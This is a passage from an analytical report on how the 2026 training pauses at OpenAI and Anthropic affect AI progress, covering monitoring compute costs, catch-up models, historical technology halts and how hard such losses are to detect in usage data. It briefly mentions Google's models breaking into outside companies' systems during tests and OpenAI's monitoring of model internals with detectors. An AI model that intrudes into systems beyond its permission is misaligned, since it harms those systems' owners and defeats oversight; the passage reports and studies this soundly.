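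Both companies had reasons to emphasise what they had given up. Fortune (2026) observed that the summer pauses came while both were reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar stock-market listings, and that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety. But Anthropic also disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining to investors, which is harder to explain as publicity. Its listing prospectus of 26 October reported the delay and warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Tech Trenches, a newsletter otherwise scathing about the announcement, accepts that something did change, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

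The newsletter's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, the six weeks would be partly a normal gap between large runs. The prospectus makes it hard to believe that there was no delay, but it doesn't show that the delay was six weeks long.

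### Rivals, staff and chips

Google kept releasing models while OpenAI and Anthropic held back. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. A chart of the best model on the market would therefore rise through the autumn even if both OpenAI and Anthropic had lost a month.

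Google is a flawed comparison group for a difference-in-differences analysis. In September it disclosed that its models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests, so it may have tightened its procedures too. Logan Kilpatrick of Google also said that month that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, so its progress may have been speeding up for reasons unrelated to the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic can't serve as comparison groups for each other, because both restricted some training in the summer.

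The length of a pause is also misleading when a company moves staff to other work. In the summer Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security work, while its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had security "exit criteria" to meet, which suggests that at least some of these moves were temporary. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that by the end of November Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. If researchers spend half a year on security, the company loses half a year of their work on capabilities, even if its chips are idle for only six weeks.

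A company that postpones pretraining probably uses its chips for something else, such as reinforcement learning on existing models, experiments or serving customers. Any of these would recover part of the loss, though it might improve current models while setting back the next generation. OpenAI needed more chips in September, when demand for GPT-6 Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Subscriber figures for that month would therefore reflect a shortage of chips as well as any effect of the pause.

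The autumn's evidence is hard to interpret mainly because models take months to reach the market. The Claude and GPT models released in November depend on pretraining that the companies did earlier. The run that Anthropic postponed to January would not have produced a product by then anyway, so the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November is not evidence about the effects of that delay. It is better evidence about Anthropic's partial pause in the summer, which seems not to have disrupted the release schedule.

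### The costs that remain

A new safeguard continues to use resources after the one-time delay of a pause has ended. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation involving tools for models at least as capable as its Sol models. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and suspicious cases go to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, though this varies widely between jobs.

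A 20% overhead means that a fixed stock of chips does 17% less useful work, since 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. If monitoring applies to half of a company's research compute, total useful work falls by about 8%. For a company whose stock of chips triples every year, that is a delay of 29 days compared with where it would have been without monitoring. If monitoring covered all of the compute, the delay would be about 61 days. On these assumptions, monitoring alone sets OpenAI's effective compute back by at least as much as the 25 days of pauses.

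This is a level effect, and it could shrink if OpenAI finds detectors that use less compute or monitors only the riskiest work. Compute is only one source of progress, so falling 29 days behind in compute would normally delay capabilities by less than 29 days.

The incidents led OpenAI both to pause training and to expand its monitoring, and it could have expanded the monitoring without pausing. Like the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 during the withdrawal, the monitoring was a consequence of the whole episode rather than a lasting effect of the interruption itself. The pause may still have given engineers time to finish the system sooner.

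Anthropic's changes include both one-off work and ongoing constraints on its researchers. Fixing more than 18,000 internal security issues is mostly a single effort. The company has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it now assesses whether major new training methods are safe and easy to monitor before it adopts them.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which he compares to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If AI does much of the research, a wait like this reduces the growth rate itself, because each improvement takes longer to contribute to the next.

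A simple model gives an idea of the size. Let *c* be the capability of a company's newest model, and suppose that progress each day is proportional to the capability of a model that is τ days old:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = a\,c(t-\tau).$$

Capability then grows at a steady rate *r*, which satisfies

$$r = a\,e^{-r\tau}.$$

If *a* is set so that capability doubles every 122 days (four months) with no wait, a 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to 131 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days to 159 to 174 days. The longer doubling time would be a growth effect, whereas postponing one training run by six weeks has at most a level effect.

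The model overstates the effect in two ways. It assumes that AI does all the research, but people still choose most of its directions. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, but writing code is only part of research. The model also assumes that without the rule, researchers would switch to each new AI model on the day it was ready. If they normally take two weeks to switch anyway, the 14-day rule barely delays them. A wait of 60 to 90 days would have a larger effect. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 after only 69 days, so Anthropic's researchers would nearly always be using the previous version.

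### How forecasters and investors reacted

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened their timelines during the same autumn. They published their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, after both of OpenAI's pauses and two weeks after Anthropic's prospectus. All of the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

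That revision does not rule out an effect from the pauses. The forecast moved by more than a year, which could easily mask a delay of a few weeks, and the forecasters might have chosen slightly earlier dates if nobody had paused. They also made the forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they evidently did not think the pauses so far amounted to one.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published by AI Futures Project in August, defines pacing as moderating when anyone in a country, or in the world, develops AI above a given level of capability. By that definition, one company's pause changes the date only if the company would have reached that level first, and by no more than its lead over the next company. Amodei puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months or less. If Anthropic led by three weeks, its six-week delay would push back the American date by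 only three weeks, because a competitor would then get there first.

Amodei's essays suggest two ways to judge the size of the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are so close together and are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But in September he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risks if it gained "an extra year or two" for work on alignment, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that.

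Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence about the delay's cost, because the company had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus. Tech Trenches also points out that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces index funds to buy the shares. Those purchases could have raised the price even if investors thought the delay would cost the company money.

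### What would be visible by mid-2027

How soon the delay could affect a product depends on how long the next generation takes from the start of pretraining to release. If it takes five months, moving the start from late November to early January would move the release from late April to early June. If it takes eight months, the release would move from late July to early September, and no effect would be visible by the end of June. In either case, outsiders would see the new release date but not the original one.

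The first useful sign will come in January, when Anthropic either begins pretraining or extends the delay. Outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on the company's account, because Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. If the evaluators confirmed the starting date and the earlier plan, that would answer much of Tech Trenches' objection.

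New Claude versions in the early spring would be a poor test of the pause's effects. At the recent spacing of 69 to 84 days, the next version of Fable would be due between 17 January and 1 February, and it would presumably build on pretraining that Anthropic has already done. Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, so a gap in releases this winter would more likely reflect that hold than the postponed training run.

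Data from inside the company could separate the two causes. A hold on releases keeps a model from customers but not from Anthropic's own researchers, so an internal measure of capability would keep rising. A delay in pretraining would hold back the internal measure as well. METR could check for such a slowdown by repeating its autumn review in the first half of 2027. A drop in the estimated speed of improvement would suggest an effect on Anthropic's progress, though the staff transfers and the 14-day rule could also explain it.

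If the delay mattered, Anthropic's updates to its current models should also bring smaller gains as spring goes on, since the company would be improving an older base model for six weeks longer than planned. Competitors would then catch up or pull ahead until the postponed model arrived. Google or OpenAI could also do this simply by performing well, so their progress would be stronger evidence that the delay mattered if Anthropic's own gains shrank at the same time.

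OpenAI's next pretraining runs may be easier to follow, because the company has decided to publish its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as pretraining improves. Unlike release dates, it would show pretraining progress separately from reinforcement learning and decisions about when to sell a model. Anthropic would have to publish results on the same text for anyone to compare the two companies this way.

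The postponed model's launch can show at most that one generation was late. Anthropic might make up the six weeks on the next generation, using what its researchers learned in the meantime, and that model is unlikely to be on sale by mid-2027.

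## Past halts in other technologies, and whether progress caught up

The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent to show whether a developer makes up the lost time. Some halts in other technologies ended decades ago, but few isolate the effect of the halt from other causes, and only one shows much sign that progress caught up. AI may differ because the stock of chips grows several-fold a year even while a company pauses training. Under plausible assumptions, that growth would let a developer gradually make up much of a short delay.

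### Two models of a restart

The two simple models in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* translate into formulas. Suppose that some measure of progress would have followed the path $x_0e^{gt}$, and that a pause of length $p$ interrupts it. In the resume model, growth restarts from the point where it stopped, so on every date after the pause

$$x(t) = x_0e^{g(t-p)}.$$

In the catch-up model, progress jumps back to the old path as soon as the pause ends:

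$$x(t) = x_0e^{gt}.$$

Suppose a company triples the compute in its largest training run every year, then pauses for six months. Without the pause, its largest run would have grown by a factor of $3^{0.5} \approx 1.73$. In the resume model, its largest run on every later date is 58% of the size it would have been. In the catch-up model, the first run after the pause is 1.73 times as large as the last one before it. If the company recovered half of the delay, it would stay three months behind, with runs 76% of the size they would have been.

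The models also differ on whether a leader that pauses gives up its lead. In the resume model, a company that is four months ahead and pauses for six ends up two months behind. In the catch-up model, it falls behind only for the last two months of the pause, then regains its four-month lead. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in June 2026 that developers in a joint pause would be tempted to cheat, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". The warning applies most strongly in the resume model. If catch-up were immediate, a developer that cheated would lose the lead when the others restarted.

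Both models treat rivals as independent, but followers learn a lot from the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones.

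Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. A follower closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month by copying, and adds *a* through its own research. If the leader halts when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right).$$

Suppose the leader is 30 points ahead and both countries advance five points a month, with four of the follower's five coming from copying the leader. The follower is then six months behind, but if the leader halts, catching up takes 12 months because there is less to copy as the gap narrows.

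If the leader restarts after six months, it is still about nine points ahead. The same equations imply that it then takes about five months to regain half of the lead it lost, because the follower's own research is slower. One country's pause leaves both countries six months behind where they would have been without it.

Gan chose the model's numbers to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so the 12 months is not a finding. The formula also suits a national halt better than one company's pause, because if only one company paused, followers could still copy from other American developers near the frontier.

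### Heninger's search for precedents

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 21 case studies of technological records and the other with 135 entries, most of which track a product's cost and output. To find overhang, he looked for a clear trend, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether a better input, such as a more powerful engine, had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

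| Case | What interrupted progress | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Land speed record | Second World War, with little progress from 1939 to 1963 | Two years of rapid gains that fell just short of the old trend, then another pause |
| Optical cables | The next design needed three technical advances at once | Rapid return to the old trend |
| Particle accelerators | Existing designs reached their limits | Rapid gains from new designs |
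| Alcohol in the United States | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | Lower consumption than before the ban |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Stricter safety rules after the 1960s | Higher construction costs, with the rules still in force |
| Recombinant DNA research | A temporary halt in 1974 | Research resumed under rules stricter than those before the halt |

Only the halt in the land speed record had an outside cause and was followed by faster growth. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, and a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Much of the 24-year gap was therefore spent waiting for the engines. An AI company whose chips are already installed would not have that wait. The record is also a poor guide to an important industry, because few people were trying to break it and even the most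 expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars.

The graph for optical cables looks most like overhang, where progress speeds up after a pause to make up for lost time, but that pause happened because the engineering was difficult. The same is true of particle accelerators. A burst of growth after someone solves a hard engineering problem doesn't show what happens when a government lifts a ban.

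Prohibition is closer to a real test of whether a technology catches up after a halt, since American industry improved during the ban and other countries kept making alcohol. Heninger found no comparable figures for the cost of production, so he relied on consumption. Consumption is an imperfect measure, because the Great Depression could also have reduced drinking, and people may drink less even if brewers have become more efficient.

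The rules on nuclear power are still in place, so whether it would catch up without them can only be predicted. Supporters hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Heninger points out that a full return to that decade's trend would make reactors about a million times cheaper. However, this figure extrapolates data from 1963 to 1966 over more than half a century. The cost of materials alone would have stopped costs from falling that far, so the comparison is of little use for judging catch-up over a few months or years. Heninger also doubts that the trend would have lasted.

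In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a halt to recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of concerns about hazardous experiments. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and set conditions for others. Regulators later relaxed some of the guidelines. Restrictions therefore outlasted the halt, but we can't tell whether research caught up without a measure of the field's output before and after.

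Heninger's one-word answer to the question in the title is "No". He expects AI progress to resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ends at all. He offers three reasons, and calls them speculative:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the coalition that won it still exists when it is due to expire.
- A ban drives away investors and staff. Money may return quickly, but people who have changed careers may not.
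- A ban on a technology also reduces demand for its inputs, so the inputs improve more slowly.

The search is weaker evidence against overhang than the answer suggests, because it found few chances for overhang to occur. A fair test needs a pause that had an outside cause and later ended, an input that kept improving, and a reliable measure of progress. Of the six cases, only the land speed record meets all three, and it partly caught up. Many of the other graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but they count against overhang only if something outside the technology caused the pause and then went away.

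His reasons also apply mainly to bans that last for years, because investors and engineers have little reason to leave a field over an 11-day halt or a six-week delay. The US government fully withdrew its order against Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, but the model returned with a stricter filter, much as DNA research resumed under stricter rules.

### Interwar navies

A reader of Heninger's post proposed the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 as another precedent. It led the great powers to limit their battleship fleets by treaty, and the limits lasted until 1936. Aircraft improved throughout that time. When the United States went to war in 1941, it built warships faster than ever.

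Heninger checked figures for many countries' total naval tonnage from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show catch-up for the US fleet and possibly the Italian one, but not for any other great power. After consulting a naval-history writer, he decided not to trust the data, because they mixed warships with support vessels and active ships with reserves, and some figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He concluded that no available series was accurate even to within a factor of two.

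One reader argued that only aircraft carriers mattered. If each small escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, the US fleet grew from the equivalent of 7.3 carriers before the war to 61.2 in 1945. Another reader replied that the US would have built a large fleet in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties.

That objection is hard to answer. The treaties lapsed while the great powers were rearming, so the end of the pause and the growth in spending have a common cause. Heninger makes a similar point about tonnage, which depends mostly on the share of income a country spends on its navy. The right comparison is with a 1945 fleet after the same war but without the treaties, and no figures exist for that.

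The navies are more useful as a warning about measurement. After the treaties, the United States built only ten new battleships but 141 carriers, because better aircraft had changed which ships were worth building. Counting battleships alone would have shown no recovery. An AI developer could likewise return from a long pause with a different kind of model, which a measure such as the size of the largest training run might miss.

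### Chips that keep accumulating

The case for treating AI differently from earlier technologies begins with how fast its main input, computing power, grows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year. At OpenAI's rate, a company that stopped training for six months would have twice as much compute at the end. Someone trying to break a speed record in 1939 could not expect comparable growth in resources.

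Heninger's point about demand for inputs is the natural objection, because AI is one of the largest markets for the chips it runs on. The strength of this objection depends on how much of AI stops. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest went to work such as ranking social-media posts and running smaller companies' models. The leading developers also use many of their chips to serve customers. A ban on training the most advanced models would therefore leave much of the demand for chips in place, and one company's pause would barely affect it.

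A pause in buying chips would do more damage than a pause in using them. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in the scale of a company's compute adds about a year between planning the compute and having it. A developer would still receive its chips on schedule if it kept its orders during a pause, but could wait years for replacements if it cancelled them. Renting would be difficult too, since the hourly price of chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, as Epoch AI reports.

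A company with enough chips for a large training run may still lack the experience to use them well. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10²⁸ calculations would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. Missing this experience matters very little in a short ban but a great deal in a long one. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, so a company that pauses for six months skips a little more than a doubling. A company that stopped for five years would need to jump about a thousandfold to return to the earlier trend, without what it would have learned from three tenfold steps.

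Progress also helps produce further progress. A better model brings in revenue, attracts researchers, provides data on how people use it and helps write the next model's code. A pause weakens each of these effects, which makes a complete catch-up less likely. Suspending only a model's use does less harm to capability, because the company can keep training. Anthropic missed out on sales and usage data during the 18 days without Fable 5, but it could keep learning how to build models.

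Some people expect a limit on compute to push researchers to find more efficient methods that would also work at larger scale after the limit ended. *Cruxes for overhang* argues that companies probably wouldn't wait for a pause to look for such methods, since finding them is already valuable. Staff who specialise in large training runs may not switch to this work easily, and some methods help only at scale. However, Anthropic expects its smaller-scale research to recover part of the six weeks it postponed, so the switch may be easier than the post suggests, at least for a short pause.

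### How quickly lost time comes back

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) presents a model in which the delay from a pause shrinks over time but doesn't disappear. Progress depends on research capacity, which grows with compute but more slowly. If compute doubles every six months and a company needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast, its research capacity doubles every year. Each milestone requires a fixed total of research. A company that pauses misses the research it would have done in those months and has to make it up later, when its greater capacity lets it do the same amount in less time.

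For a six-month pause, a milestone due $t_0$ months after the pause begins arrives after $t_1$ months instead, where

$$2^{t_1/12} = 2^{t_0/12} + 2^{6/12} - 1.$$

The table's middle column uses Gan's assumption. The other two apply the same formula to research that responds less or more strongly to compute. In all three, compute doubles every six months.

| Milestone due, after the pause begins | Delay if 16 times the compute doubles research speed | Delay if 4 times does | Delay if 2 times does |
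|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 4.4 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 4.3 months | 3.3 months | 1.9 months |
| 18 months | 3.7 months | 2.4 months | 1.0 month |

The next model is delayed by the full length of the pause in every column, so the first release after a pause can't show which assumption is right. Later models are delayed less because a month of research in the second year is worth more than a month lost in the first. The delay still shrinks in Gan's model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research. If compute stopped growing, the delay would not shrink, as in the resume model.

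How much of the lost time comes back therefore depends on whether compute or ideas limit progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that compute does. They assume that new algorithms come from experiments, and that the number of experiments depends on compute. The length of task AI can complete then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. Their equation for algorithms resembles Gan's, so it also implies that a company would gradually make up the time lost to a pause as long as its compute kept growing.

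They tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same methods but different amounts of training compute. A single slope relating compute to task length explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The relationship flattened for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. The test also covers only training compute. Whether lost ideas are recovered after a pause depends on their assumption about experiments, and comparing models built with the same methods cannot test that assumption.

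Progress in 2026 is evidence against a strict version of their theory. By June, the length of task that AI can complete was growing faster than before, while Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to keep growing at about the same fourfold rate. If AI's own contribution to research explains the speedup, ideas may depend less on compute than they did, which would put the industry nearer the left-hand column of the table. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so compute could become the limit again.

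After a long pause by many developers, progress could also be faster than it had ever been. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff, a burst of progress driven by AI doing AI research, once the agreement ended. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the danger is greatest if a shortage of compute would have prevented such a burst without the pause. In that case, the pause would cause an acceleration that might otherwise never have happened.

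Gan models how much faster a country could advance after its chips have piled up during a pause. Two countries pause together while their compute keeps doubling every six months, and the one that is six months behind then secretly restarts. It would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it restarted at once, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two. Compute grows 16-fold in those two years, but the catch-up is only about twice as fast because the extra chips make the follower's own research four times as productive without speeding up its copying, which supplies about four-fifths of its progress at the start. The scenario is illustrative, but it suggests that even a large stock of idle chips would not produce an instant jump. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days combined, and a company whose compute grows fourfold a year adds only about 10% in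 that time.

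## How large a lasting effect must be before the data can show it

If demand for AI triples every year, an 18-day delay in its growth leaves it permanently about 5% below the path it would have followed. A loss of that size would probably not show up in ordinary usage data, because weekly usage varies by several percent even without a suspension and its growth rate changes from month to month. A provider that is short of chips can also sell as much as before even after losing some customers.

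### The arithmetic of a weekly series

Suppose a researcher has eight weeks of usage figures from before a suspension and eight from after it. The researcher already knows the trend and has removed it, and the weekly figures still vary around it with a standard deviation of 5%. The difference between the two eight-week averages then has a standard error of

$$5\%\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{8}} = 2.5\%.$$

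By convention, researchers call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 4.9%, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. A true loss of 4.9% would pass that test only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the usual standard, the true loss has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest true change that the data can reliably tell from noise, is therefore

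$$(1.96+0.84)\times 2.5\% = 7\%.$$

This calculation assumes that weeks are independent, but busy weeks usually follow other busy weeks. If half of each week's deviation carries over to the next, the standard error in a long series grows by a factor of √3, and the minimum detectable effect rises to about 12%. For blocks of only eight weeks, the exact figure is about 11%. *Panel Data and Experimental Design* (Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, 2019) shows that carry-over makes each average less reliable, but that correlation between the weeks before and the weeks after makes a difference easier to detect. Little of that correlation would remain across an 18-day gap.

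| Weekly variation and method | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a lasting 5% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent weeks, known trend | 2.5% | 7% | 52% |
| 5%, half of each deviation carries over, known trend | 4.3% | 12% | 21% |
| 5%, independent weeks, trend estimated from the same 16 weeks | 5.0% | 14% | 17% |
| 20%, independent weeks, known trend | 10% | 28% | 8% |

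Estimating the trend doubles the standard error because a drop in level is hard to tell from a slightly flatter slope over 16 weeks. Simulations give similar results when both problems occur together. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated thousands of series with an interruption halfway through. With 20 periods, noise of 10% and half of each deviation carrying over to the next period, only a jump of 30% was reliably detectable. At 5% noise, the equivalent jump is roughly 15%.

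The 20% row is more realistic for a single model. In the week of 5–11 October 2026, total traffic on OpenRouter grew 3.6%, while use of Claude Opus 5.5 rose 104%, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

Adding weeks of data would make smaller losses detectable, but only slowly. To detect a 5% loss, the researcher would need 16 independent weeks on each side of the suspension, or about 47 if half of each week's deviation carries over to the next. With the same carryover, detecting a 3% loss would take about two and a half years of data on each side, and the industry would have changed greatly over that time.

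Short series can also produce exaggerated estimates. In the 12% case, an estimate has to reach 8.5% to count as significant, so if the true loss is 5%, any study that finds a significant loss will overstate it by at least 70%. A large estimate from one brief suspension therefore deserves some suspicion, and a finding of "no significant effect" is weak evidence that nothing lasted.

### Extrapolating a changing growth rate

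The 5% figure is based on use tripling every year, but some measures of AI use grow much faster. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (Walker, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026. At that pace, an 18-day delay would leave weekly tokens about 15% below their previous trend. The average price per token fell by about 80% over the same period, so spending grew more slowly, and the same delay would leave it about 11% below its previous trend.

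If growth were steady, a gap of 15% would exceed most of the thresholds in the table, but OpenRouter's growth is uneven. 一色 (2026), in *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと*, read about 115 trillion tokens from OpenRouter's chart for the first week of September. Usage then grew roughly 13% a week, reaching 164 trillion by the end of the month, but growth was under 4% by the second week of October. An error of one percentage point in the weekly growth rate makes the counterfactual about 8% too high or too low after eight weeks. Launches also add sudden jumps. In late August, one free model reportedly reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days, about 15% of the platform's total in early September.

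Spending has been just as hard to extrapolate. Businesses in Ramp's data increased their spending on tokens by 42% in July 2026 but by only 1.5% over August and September, according to UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*. A researcher who extended July's growth would have expected spending to double in those two months. A suspension at the end of July would have appeared to halve spending permanently, although Ramp attributes the slowdown to price competition and tighter budgets.

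Revisions to the data are another source of error. Ramp first put July spending among the top 1% of its businesses at $7,976 per employee. Econ Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* gives $9,873 for the same month, after Ramp added more AI vendors to its estimates. Most of the apparent rise from $7,976 in July to $10,200 in October therefore probably reflects the revision.

### When chips are the limit

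Even perfect usage data might not show a lasting loss of demand if the provider could not serve everyone in the first place. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 units of work a day and its customers want 130. It withdraws a model that supplied 10 of the 100. Even if every user of that model gives up, customers are still waiting for 30 units, and the freed chips can serve 10 of them. The company sells 100 units a day throughout, and its chips draw about as much electricity as before. If a fifth of the withdrawn model's users never return, demand falls from 130 to 128, and the company still sells 100.

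Token counts could even rise. If the withdrawn model needed twice as much computing per token as the models that replace it, the same chips would produce twice as many tokens.

Much of the industry was short of computing power in the months around the order against Claude Fable 5. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic began limiting access at busy times and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free up computing power. In April, GitHub stopped taking new subscribers for its programming assistant. Google told Meta in March that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Meta asked its staff to conserve tokens, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). There would therefore have been other work in June for any chips the withdrawal freed, which is one reason we can't tell from OpenRouter's and Ramp's totals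 how much demand the withdrawal destroyed.

The shortage had not ended by the autumn. Amazon's chief executive expects demand to exceed the company's capacity into 2027, according to IRIB News' *کمبود ظرفیت پردازشی؛ توسعه هوش مصنوعی کند میشود؟* (2026). In November, Sam Altman of OpenAI also said supply was lagging behind demand, but warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

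But the shortage did not affect every service equally. UA.News reports that in September OpenAI halved the prices it charges developers for two GPT-6 models, and Anthropic cut the prices of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A company that is turning customers away has little reason to cut prices unless its models have become much cheaper to run. A suspension in the autumn might therefore have reduced total use more visibly than one in the spring.

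During a shortage, lost demand shows up as fewer refused requests, shorter waits, looser usage limits and lower chip rental prices. Providers rarely publish how many requests they refuse or how long customers wait.

### Electricity that few people measure

Electricity use is even harder to study. The International Energy Agency projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030, growing about 15% a year. At that rate, an 18-day delay would leave it only 0.7% below what it would otherwise have been.

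No public series is precise enough to show a change of that size. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) stated in November 2026 that no source comprehensively measures energy use at data centres, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency proposes to survey about 1,400 data centres of at least 1 megawatt once a year and to publish only aggregate figures. If a suspension cut every American data centre's electricity use by 5% for 18 days, far more than the loss of one model could, the annual total would fall by 0.25%.

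The surveys so far have been smaller. In March, the EIA began voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, asking each about at least one data centre (EIA (2026)). The agency's head, Tristan Abbey, described the industry as one that "we don't have a lot of visibility into", according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. The EIA abandoned a survey of cryptocurrency mines in 2024 after two mining companies sued.

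Federal regulators have approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers drawing 50 megawatts or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The register would help researchers find these sites, but studying a suspension would also require hourly readings. Grid readings would miss electricity that data centres generate themselves. The research firm Cleanview counts at least 46 data centres, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that rely on their own power sources, according to the Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*.

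### What people expect the length to be

The effects of a short suspension can also be a poor guide to those of a long one, because people react to the length they expect. Suppose a business loses $2,000 a day without its usual model, and connecting its software to a second supplier costs $60,000. The investment pays off only if the suspension lasts longer than 30 days. A business that expects a 10-day suspension will accept the $20,000 loss and change nothing. One that expects 90 days will connect the second supplier and probably keep the connection when its usual model returns.

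Multiplying the lasting effect of the 10-day gap by nine would therefore wrongly predict no lasting effect from the 90-day gap. Across many businesses, the lasting effect would increase more smoothly because their costs differ, but it would still grow faster than the length of the gap. The same applies to staff retraining and equipment purchases.

Contracts delay the response further. Reporter.gr's *Καταναλώνουμε περισσότερη τεχνητή νοημοσύνη απ' όση μπορούμε να... παράξουμε*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. An 18-day suspension is 1.6% of a three-year contract. A customer who wanted less computing afterwards would keep paying until the contract ended, long after most studies had stopped collecting data. Businesses that buy access to models are less constrained,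 because according to Econ Lab they have more bargaining power than the sellers and find it increasingly easy to switch. A suspension could therefore change which models businesses choose within weeks, but its effects on investment might not appear for years.

A suspension can last longer or shorter than people expect. In Italy, ChatGPT's users had no date to plan around until the regulator set its 30 April deadline, 12 days into the block. If Fable 5's customers feared in June that the American order would last for months, some may have prepared for a long ban, and their reaction would overstate the effect of an 18-day suspension that was known in advance to be short. Nobody appears to have surveyed them while the order was in force.

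### How the reason for a pause distorts the comparison

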